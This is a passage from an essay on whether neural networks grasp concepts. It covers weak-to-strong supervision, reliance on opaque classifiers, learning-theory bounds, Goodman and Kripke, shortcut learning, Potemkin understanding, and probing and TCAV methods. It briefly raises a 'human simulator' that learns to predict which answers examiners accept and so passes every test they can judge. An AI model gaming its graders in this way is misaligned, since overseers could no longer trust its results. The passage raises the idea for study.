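If a network learned only what its labellers would say, it could never become better than they are. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the fallible human labeller. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task, which it learned imperfectly. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers to see how well it could have done. They measured the result by the share of the gap that the student had closed:

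share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would also get 60% and recover none of the gap.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was the student on 22 language tasks. With a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, it typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% after Burns and colleagues added a term to the training error that rewarded confident answers, even those that contradicted the labels. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the student usually recovered only about 10%.

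The student could outdo its supervisor because it had already learned a great deal from text. For example, it did not need the labels to learn what makes a film review favourable, only to learn that this was what the task was about. Boyd's householder similarly needed one fact and supplied the rest. This explanation doesn't apply to the retina network, which had no comparable background knowledge of how men's and women's retinas differ.

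The experiment also partly addresses the worry about human simulators. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, so they were not simply learning to reproduce the supervisor. But Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's errors, because the strong model's training text is full of human opinion. They also pointed out that people had already written about the tasks they used. A future system might have to learn things that no one has put into words.

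Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved in 2024 that, under certain simplifying assumptions, a student model trained on a supervisor's labels improves on the supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with those labels after training. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that students gain more when they and their supervisors know different things, and that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike, which would leave less to gain. Both papers fit the idea that the labels point the student to something it can already do.

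### Relying on an opaque classifier

Once a classifier is in use, people in turn accept its verdicts on authority, often without being able to check how it reached them. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018) defends this kind of reliance on computer simulations whose workings nobody can follow in full. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. Its makers can assess reliability by checking that the program calculates correctly, comparing its results with data, and testing whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions. They can also consider the record of similar methods and what experts know about the subject. Durán later extended the view to medical AI.

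A doctor who knows that a retina classifier has scored well on thousands of new patients is therefore better placed than BonJour's clairvoyant, who had no evidence of his own reliability. But she still has to decide which score applies to her patient. The network that Korot and colleagues trained scored lower on photographs from the eye hospital than on its held-out photographs. If her patient has an unusual disease that neither set contained, it isn't obvious that she can learn much from either score. Someone who knew which marks the network used could check whether the disease affects them. A doctor who doesn't know this can still be justified in relying on the network, but it is harder for her to tell when she is.

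Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, concludes that a network's outputs are warranted only when the network is embedded in practices that monitor its reliability and tie it to established science. He regards the network as an instrument that can carry knowledge, and gives most of the credit for competence to the people and institutions that train, test and correct it. On this view, most of what justifies a doctor in relying on a network's verdict lies outside the network.

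Rico Hauswald asks in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) whether an AI system could be an authority in the way that a human expert is. One objection is that experts deliberately tell people what they believe, while AI systems seem to have neither beliefs nor purposes. Hauswald answers that this model of authority can be modified to include AI systems, and that other models do not define authority by the passing on of beliefs. Lackey's schoolteacher makes the first answer easier to accept. The retina classifier still differs from a human expert, however, because it cannot take in questions. A doctor can ask a human radiologist whether she considered the patient's earlier surgery, and the radiologist may then withdraw her opinion.

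In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan asks what people can learn about the world from such a model beyond its verdicts. She argues that the main limit is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models, rather than the model's opacity. One of her examples is a network that recognises skin cancer from photographs. Dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance is connected with disease, so the network can add to people's understanding of cancer even though its workings are obscure. Another network sorted photographs of faces by sexual orientation, and its makers took its success to support a theory about hormones before birth. Sullivan objects that nothing tied the network to that theory. It might have been picking up on grooming or on how people choose to present themselves.

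Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), reply that this depends on what "understanding" means. If it only requires learning that a mole's appearance can indicate cancer, Sullivan is right, but that is a modest claim. If it requires being able to explain why certain moles indicate cancer, people need to know which features the network uses and how, and the network's opacity makes that difficult. The example of the faces seems to support them. Independent studies of grooming and hormones would help, but the most direct way to tell whether the network was responding to either would be to identify the features it used.

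The retina classifier does well by Durán and Formanek's standard but poorly by Sullivan's. Thousands of test results show that it is reliable for patients like those it was tested on, but no one could link it to an established account of how men's and women's retinas differ, because ophthalmologists had none. A doctor could reasonably accept its classification of a patient's sex without learning anything about eyes from it.

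## Why a high test score leaves the concept open, and tests that go further

The retina classifier got its score on patients whose photographs were not used in its training. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from examples work on new cases, gives a reason to take such a score seriously. Under certain conditions, a rule that fits a sample will also be right about nearly all new cases. But this guarantee covers only new cases of the same kind, and two rules that agree on all of those may belong to different concepts.

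### What a sample can guarantee

Suppose a learner wants to recognise edible mushrooms by checking twenty yes-or-no marks, such as whether there is a ring on the stem. Each candidate rule is a list of the marks an edible mushroom must have. Every mark is either on the list or off it, so there are 2²⁰ candidates, or 1,048,576. Call the set of candidates H and their number |H|. An expert labels m mushrooms picked at random from a wood, and the learner adopts any rule that gets all of them right. If

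m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the adopted rule is wrong about at most a share ε of the mushrooms in that wood.

A rule that misclassifies more than a share ε of mushrooms gets a random mushroom right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m in the sample right with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the formula.

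For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so the learner needs 1,686 mushrooms. She can then be 95% confident that her rule errs on no more than one mushroom in a hundred. Doubling the number of candidate rules would add only about 70 mushrooms to the sample.

Applied directly to a large network, the formula is hopeless. If a computer stores each of the retina classifier's 22 million weights in 32 bits, there are 2^704,000,000 possible settings, and the formula requires nearly 49 billion photographs. A held-out test gets round this because by then there is only one rule to check. With |H| = 1, a run of 300 random patients without a mistake would give the same assurance. (Similar formulas cover rules that make some mistakes, as the retina classifier does.)

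The proof assumes that future mushrooms come from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose that every mushroom in this wood with a ring on its stem also has a brown cap. A rule that requires a ring and a rule that requires both a ring and a brown cap then classify every mushroom there the same way. More examples from the wood cannot distinguish the two rules, whether they are used for training or for a held-out test. In another wood the rules may classify half the mushrooms differently, and the formula does not limit how large that difference can be.

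### Grue, quus and cows on dark nights

Nelson Goodman raised a version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

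Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition does not show that the property is artificial, because the definition needs a date only if one starts with "green" and "blue". He defined "bleen" as applying to blue things examined before the date and to green things not examined before it. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". Goodman thought we favour "green" because people have a long record of making predictions with it. A newly trained image classifier has no such record. Its architecture and training method determine which of the rules that fit the data it ends up with, and they may not favour the rule a person would choose.

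Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), asked a similar question about meaning. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply his argument to language models. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

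x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Her past sums fit both plus and quus. The sceptic accepts the arithmetic but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, for which the right answer is 125, rather than quus, for which it is 5. Her having always been disposed to answer 125 doesn't settle this, because she is also disposed to make mistakes, like Millikan's child who calls lions "kitty".

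Kripke's solution relies on a community whose members keep correcting one another's sums. As Barman and colleagues point out, a model's test answers are compared only with a fixed record of past judgments. They conclude that success on a finite set of tests cannot establish that a model has acquired a rule. The same is true of people, so the argument alone gives no reason to think that an accountant, but not a network, has acquired the rule for addition.

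Their experiment tested models on sums of increasing length. The models were nearly perfect up to the longest numbers in their training, but accuracy fell sharply beyond them. Six remedies from earlier research extended the range, some by a good deal, but accuracy still fell sharply past it. People make mistakes in long sums too, but one would expect these to increase gradually, through slips and lapses of memory. A sudden drop at the edge of the training data suggests that the models had learned something more like quus than addition.

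This doesn't have to happen. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that worked out operations missing from its training data and wrote them down as steps in a derivation. The task was artificial, and the result shows only that such learning is possible in principle.

Fodor discussed a related puzzle, the disjunction problem. Suppose an animal has an internal state that horses cause, and that cows sometimes cause on dark nights. These causes fit two meanings equally well. If the state means "horse", as we would like to say, the cows cause mistakes, but if it means "horse or cow on a dark night", the animal is never wrong. Similarly, if a network's training pictures included no cows at night, the labels fit both meanings.

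Fodor's answer was that cows trigger the state only because horses do, and not the other way round. If horses stopped triggering it, cows on dark nights would stop too, but if the animal's night vision improved and cows stopped triggering it, horses still would. An engineer could test the second claim on a network by training it further on cows at night and then checking its answers on horses. The first claim is harder to test because she would have to stop the network responding to horses without disturbing anything else, and it isn't clear what would count as having done that.

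### A network that cannot sort the even numbers

For some concepts, we can prove without running a test that some kinds of classifier will fail outside a limited range. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) proves that no standard feedforward network can sort all whole numbers into even and odd. Most image classifiers are feedforward, meaning that no layer passes its results back to an earlier one.

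Suppose a network takes a number as a single input and answers "even" when its score is at least 0.5. To sort 1, 2, 3 and so on correctly, its score has to cross 0.5 at every step. If the network has one layer of 100 units, each of which replaces a negative total with zero, the graph of its score has at most 101 straight pieces. Each piece can cross 0.5 only once, so the network can correctly sort at most 102 consecutive numbers. More layers allow more crossings, but always a finite number, so beyond some point the network gives every number the same answer and is right half the time.

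A large enough network can approximate almost any function, but the well-known theorem that establishes this holds only within a bounded range. Achille and Soatto also describe ways around this limit. A network that feeds its results back into itself can subtract one repeatedly, switching between "even" and "odd" each time. A network that receives the number as a string of digits can ignore all but the last digit.

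This doesn't rule out a perfect retina classifier, because a photograph with a fixed number of pixels can take only finitely many forms. But the theorem does show that a network could be right about every number up to a billion and still contain nothing that amounts to the rule. A child who has learned only the last-digit method, that even numbers end in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, can sort every number correctly without realising that an even number of sweets can be shared equally between two people. Achille and Soatto define understanding a concept as arriving, after finitely many examples, at a program that gets every case right. By that definition the child understands evenness, so what they call understanding is closer to perfect sorting.

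### Shortcuts

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was watching for the slight movements people made when he reached the right number. Researchers have named the same fault in classifiers after him. A network uses a shortcut when it relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but is not part of the concept, much as D'Amato and Van Sant's monkeys did with reddish patches.

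Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut in a classifier that picked out horses in a standard collection of photographs. They calculated how much each part of a picture contributed to the classifier's score for "horse". In many of the horse pictures, a corner with a watermark naming the picture's source contributed heavily. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had this watermark. Removing it made the classifier stop reporting a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the classifier report one. The test pictures came from the same collection and had the same watermarks, so the test score did not reveal the shortcut.

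Even without a single obvious shortcut, training may not determine which rule a classifier learns. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained dozens of copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost equally well on held-out pictures, but their scores varied much more when the researchers changed the contrast or made the pictures blocky. Similarly, copies of a network that looked for eye disease in retinal photographs had nearly the same test score but differed more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from training. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification, because the data and the test do not determine which of many possible networks training produces.

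If one of those copies had grasped the concept and another had not, nobody could have told which was which from the test score. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that there is little reason to expect networks to arrive at human concepts. People need shared concepts partly to talk to one another, and they use them for many different tasks. A network that only has to sort pictures can often manage with shortcuts. This explains how a network could do without our concepts, but it doesn't show that any particular network does.

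Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showed that some of the cues networks rely on are invisible to people but not accidental. They started with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that they look unchanged to a person, but enough that a network misclassifies them. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, chose a new class for each one at random, altered the picture until a trained network put it in that class, and then labelled it with that class. The new labels made no sense to a person, since a picture that looked exactly like a dog might be labelled "cat".

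Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. It got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could not have learned this from the visible content of the training pictures, because the labels had been chosen without regard to it. It must have learned from the faint alterations, and the patterns in them must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

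Unlike the watermark, which has nothing to do with horses, these patterns really do go with cats. They can be good cues even though people can't see them, just as bees find flowers partly by ultraviolet markings that are invisible to us. The trouble is that someone can add the patterns to a picture of a dog without making the animal any more like a cat, and the network, which has no other cue to correct it, then gives the wrong answer. If the retina classifier relies on patterns like these, they may be good evidence of a patient's sex in ordinary photographs. The classifier would then deserve its score, but only pictures that nobody had tampered with would be sorted so reliably.

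Many systems now begin with a general-purpose network trained on unlabelled data, which other people then adapt to particular tasks. Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) found that such networks can learn shortcuts before anyone has chosen a task, when there are no labels to cause them. One network represented certain chest X-rays as similar partly because of writing in the margins, and a Covid-19 detector built on it had the same fault. In another case, a system for spotting faulty products relied on fine detail close to noise, and it did worse when the software's method of shrinking images changed.

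Language tests have shortcuts too. In one older test, the model reads that a tree has crashed through a roof and that the owner has to get it removed, or get it repaired, and must say what "it" refers to. Common sense is enough to tell that "removed" goes with the tree and "repaired" with the roof. According to Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a model can also get the right answer because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees.

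One way to catch this is to change a familiar problem so that the familiar answer no longer works. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on well-known logic puzzles altered in this way. The models tended to repeat polished reasoning from the original puzzle and rarely adjusted it to the new one. Newer models did only slightly better than older ones, though the comparison includes no models released after 2025.

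### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Examiners can usually judge a student's understanding from a handful of questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) try to explain why this works for people and to determine whether it should work for language models.

Their explanation is that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is five, eight, five will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each relevant string of text as valid or invalid, f* is the correct one, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that

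if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every question in a keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. But if a language model can have interpretations outside F_h, it might answer the same questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

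The researchers took a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models each defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2%. They then gave the models three kinds of task for the concepts they had defined correctly. In classification, a model had to label an example as an instance of the concept or not. In generation, it had to produce an instance that met extra conditions, such as a slant rhyme on a given theme. In editing, it had to change a text so that the text became an instance or stopped being one.

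| Model | Wrong in classification | Wrong in generation | Wrong in editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues printed the classification rates at twice these values, so that 1 would correspond to guessing, and gave 0.55 as the overall figure. (Another printing of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* has 0.44, but its figures for the individual models are the same and average 0.55.)

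In one example, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but then, given sides of 7 and 2, it named an impossible length for the remaining side. It also explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and, when asked, recognised that they did not.

The researchers tested this kind of inconsistency separately. They had nine models write instances and non-instances of each concept and then, in a fresh conversation, classify what they had written. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its earlier answers 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of a slant rhyme would classify its own bad examples as slant rhymes. GPT-4o often rejected them, which suggests that it had no single idea of a slant rhyme.

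A blog post titled *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* raises the serious objection that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, stating a definition correctly does not establish understanding in people either, and a model that fails in the same way has not shown a kind of misunderstanding that people never have. The beginner who memorises the field guide and picks the wrong mushroom fails in this way, although she may lack a trained eye, which counting syllables does not require. The post also complains that the study did not measure human performance on the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but without a human score it is hard to say how unusual error rates of 27.5% or 40% are.

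The post's complaint about the doubled figures is weaker. Its author halves all the rates to undo the scaling, but the researchers doubled only the classification rates, so the post's figures for generation and editing are half what they should be.

The labels for the psychological biases are also open to dispute. The models judged posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and an answer counted as correct if it matched what most of three hired experts had said. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about 41% of these posts but only 9% of the game theory examples, which have clear answers. Some of its apparent errors about biases may just be disagreements with the experts.

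The researchers counted a model as understanding a concept if it answered ten further classification questions correctly. Models that had given a correct definition met this standard for 19% of concepts. When they also had to answer four classification questions correctly beforehand, the figure rose to only 40%. The standard is strict, though, since someone who was right 95% of the time would get ten in a row about 60% of the time.

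The seven models are old, so these rates do not describe current ones. Newer studies have found similar gaps between tasks, but their results make it harder to treat every gap as a failure to understand. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses stories in which someone lacks a piece of information, such as a shopper who picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. A version of Llama recognised what the characters knew 99.4% of the time, but it correctly predicted or judged their behaviour only 27.5% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the model was probably answering as if the shopper knew about the mould. Giving the models help in the prompt or adjusting their weights recovered part of the lost accuracy. Where a hint is enough to correct the answer, the model had the knowledge and failed to use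 it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and a short list of words. They used an accuracy score that is 1 for a perfect answer and falls with both wrong inclusions and omissions. The largest model in their main series scored 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time but 0.48 when it had to write out all the words that fitted. When asked to express the rule as code, the models scored about 0.99. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, the gap between judging and listing almost disappeared. The more likely explanation for these results is that listing makes extra demands, including knowing when to stop, since it would be odd to say that the models lacked the concept of a double letter when they listed words but had it when they wrote code. Some of the failures in the Potemkin study, especially in generation,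 may have a similar explanation.

### Street maps and orbits

A concept usually belongs to a larger body of knowledge, and tests can check whether a system's answers fit together as that knowledge requires. Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran such a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using the street map of New York as the body of knowledge. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in the city. Given a start and a destination, the models nearly always produced a legal route to the right place, so they would pass any ordinary test of street knowledge.

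Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the models' routes were consistent with a real map. A model should allow the same continuations after two different routes to the same junction, and different continuations after routes to different junctions. The models often failed both checks. When the researchers reconstructed a map from a model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. These errors also affected the driving, as forcing a detour at roughly one turn in a hundred reduced one model's success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

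A driver with a poor mental map might also get lost after a detour, but she would know that two roads had brought her to the same corner. The models trained on random journeys did better than those trained on efficient ones, probably because random journeys include parts of the city and combinations of turns that efficient ones miss. So the fault was partly in the training data, and a transformer can learn a better map from more varied examples.

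Vafa and other colleagues set a harder problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. All the paths followed Newton's law of gravitation, on which the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then trained the network a little further, on a small number of examples, to predict the forces. If it had been using Newton's law to predict the orbits, it should have needed very few. Its predictions were poor, and when a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found one unlike Newton's, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

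As in Lea's test for animals, the researchers taught the network something new and observed which other cases the learning carried over to. The network evidently had no representation of force that it could use for a new task. But predicting orbits does not require one. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them, and he certainly had the concept of a planet. The result is evidence against crediting the network with Newtonian mechanics, but it does not show which simpler regularities the network had learned, or whether any of them counts as a concept.

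### A system that passed every test

Suppose a system had none of these faults. It sorted pictures from any camera, ignored watermarks and faint alterations, wrote correct definitions and examples, found its way after detours, and applied what it knew about orbits to forces. Some quus-like rule would still fit everything it had done. The same is true of every person who has passed an exam, so it isn't a reason to doubt the system in particular. As the tests become more varied, a wrong rule has to be more contrived to fit them all.

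On an ability-based account, such a system would understand the concept, or at least as much of it as the tests had covered. On a model-based account, its success would be strong evidence of understanding but would leave open what was producing the answers. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models invented rules of language and found that their answers shifted in the direction the rules required, even in a translation task with strict constraints. It concludes that this success supports the idea that the models represent the rules abstractly, but doesn't show how. The models could be using one general mechanism or many narrower ones that happened to cover the tests. A system relying on narrower mechanisms would be more likely to fail on a new test, but nobody could tell from its past results that it was that kind of system.

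People also have to mark the tests. A system that had learned to predict which answers its examiners would accept, like the human simulator that Christiano and his co-authors describe, would pass every test the examiners could judge.

Few of these tests are possible for the retina classifier because it has a single output. Its makers could test it on new cameras, on other populations and on photographs altered to remove one mark at a time. Suppose it passed all of these tests, and doctors then found a hormone treatment that made women's retinas look like men's. The classifier would label the treated women male because it receives only the photograph. A doctor who knew about the treatment would not, because she can consider what she knows about a patient as well as how the retina looks.

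## Finding concepts in a network's activations

Testing for understanding on a model-based account requires evidence from inside the network. Anyone with access to the network can record all its activations for any input, but it is hard to tell whether a pattern in them corresponds to a concept. Most methods start with labelled examples of the concept and look for something their activations have in common.

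### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the retina classifier, which reports only a patient's sex, also registers whether the patient is over sixty. She runs photographs of patients of known age through the network and records the activations of one layer. Then she trains a second, much smaller classifier, called a probe, to tell from those activations alone which patients are over sixty. The network's own weights stay as they were. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

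p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations for one photograph, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is one more adjustable number. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability p between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88.

Each photograph is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer. The weights w define a direction in that space, and the probe measures how far along it each point lies. If the probe does well on held-out photographs, a flat boundary separates most of the older patients from the younger ones.

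But a probe is itself a classifier, so we can also ask whether its reliable sorting shows a grasp of the concept. The probe may be relying on a shortcut, or it may have learned on its own to recognise age from activations that do little more than pass on the information in the photograph. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a layer preserves all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. In that case the probe's success would not be evidence that the network has a concept of age.

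### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can do by itself. They used ELMo, a language network from 2018 that turns each word of a sentence into a list of activations, and trained probes to read off the word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. Then they invented a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a tag at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always have the tag for an adverb. Knowing grammar is no help with this task. A probe can succeed only by working out which word it has been given and memorising that word's tag. They defined

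selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is the most accurate by a tenth of a percentage point. But it also learned most of a meaningless assignment of tags, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe could memorise much of that assignment.

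Hewitt and Liang also tried a version of the network in which the layers that combine neighbouring words had never been trained. A linear probe on this version got 96.3% of the parts of speech right, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6, against 31.4. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe can do well just by identifying the word, and the probe on the untrained version seems to have relied on this more heavily. Comparing accuracy alone could therefore lead one to underestimate what training taught the second layer about grammar.

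The more powerful probe also tended to mistake singular names ending in "s", such as the "Systems" in a company's name, for plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it made its own distinction by combining two cues, being a name and ending in "s". They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, whereas other researchers had compared them to thermometers.

Selectivity is a disputed measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a different kind of probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a random task is due entirely to the probe. This objection is fair, because the activations also contain information about a word's identity, and a probe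 that extracts it has found something in them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure, based on how briefly one could communicate the labels to someone who already had the activations. A probe that is complicated or needs many examples does worse on this measure, even if it is accurate.

Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead it to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels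 than on the shuffled ones, so they had picked up more than position.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a much clearer case in networks trained to track whether a quantity was odd or even. Probes for this distinction were right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. The probes could not have achieved this by memorising, so the activations must have contained the distinction in a form that was easy to extract.

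### Concept activation vectors

Even a very selective probe for age would not show that age affects the retina classifier's prediction of sex. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method meant to connect a concept with the network's output.

To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, a user collects some photographs of striped things and some random photographs. In some experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. She feeds both sets into the network, records one layer's activations and trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. "Striped" need not be one of the network's own categories.

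The user then calculates whether moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the score for "zebra". If g(h) is that score as a function of the layer's activations, the sensitivity for a photograph x is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [g(h + εv) − g(h)] / ε = ∇g(h) · v

where ∇g(h) lists how fast the score rises as each activation increases. In a layer of two units, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and ∇g(h) = (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would make the network slightly more confident that the picture shows a zebra. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If it is positive for 90 out of 100 photographs, the score is 0.9, however small the individual sensitivities are.

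Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and accept the result only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

Kim and colleagues also made a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits and ties. They suggest using such rankings to reveal biases in the example pictures. The ranking also shows that a vector named after one concept can point partly towards another.

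### How the examples affect the result

Because the user defines the concept by choosing examples, different examples might give different results. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, on a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the network once with each of two standard collections of photographs in which people had labelled the objects. The objects that best explained the classification "hockey arena" included grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one collection, but were playthings and roads with the other. The researchers also labelled 123 of the network's units according to the objects that activated them, and 60 received very different labels from the two collections. For example, one unit was labelled a pool-table detector with the first collection and a horse detector with the second.

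They then used each collection to compute its own vector for each of the 32 concepts that both contained. Most vectors separated the examples in their own collection well, with an average area under the curve of about 0.9. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The two vectors for "rock" were almost exactly at right angles.

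Both vectors may still pick out rocks, since many different boundaries can separate the same examples in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and each collection may favour a different cue. But the result makes it hard to say that the network has one direction for rocks and that the method has found it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the make-up of the collections, since dogs appear in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% of those in the other. They advise using examples that resemble the network's training data.

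Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many of the concepts in such explanations are harder to learn than the verdicts they are supposed to explain. One method explained "bathroom" in terms of toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. The team trained linear classifiers on the activations of a similar network, and these recognised each of the five objects less well than the scene network recognised bathrooms. If toilets are harder to detect than bathrooms, the network is unlikely to be identifying bathrooms by first detecting toilets.

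Concepts that usually occur together cause further trouble. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied networks trained to report concepts, such as the colour of a bird's bill. When they edited the bill out of a photograph, a network still described it confidently. For two of the three bill concepts in their example, it did so even when the whole head was missing. The network presumably inferred the bill from the rest of the bird.

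In another experiment, a network was trained on computer-generated scenes in which a ring and a faceted ball always appeared together, then tested on scenes where the two shapes occurred independently. It was right about whether a ring was present 99.5% of the time, but right about the faceted ball only 43.1% of the time. It had apparently learned to recognise the ring and used it as a sign of both shapes, much as Fodor's imaginary sorter used barking to recognise dogs.

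Such correlations can also mislead TCAV. Suppose that one layer of the retina classifier had two units, with activations h₁ and h₂, and that the score for "male" was 3h₁. The second unit rises with the patient's age but has no effect on the score. If the researcher's examples of older patients happened to be mostly men, h₁ would also tend to be high for them, and the vector for "old" might come out as (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity would then be

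S = (3, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.8

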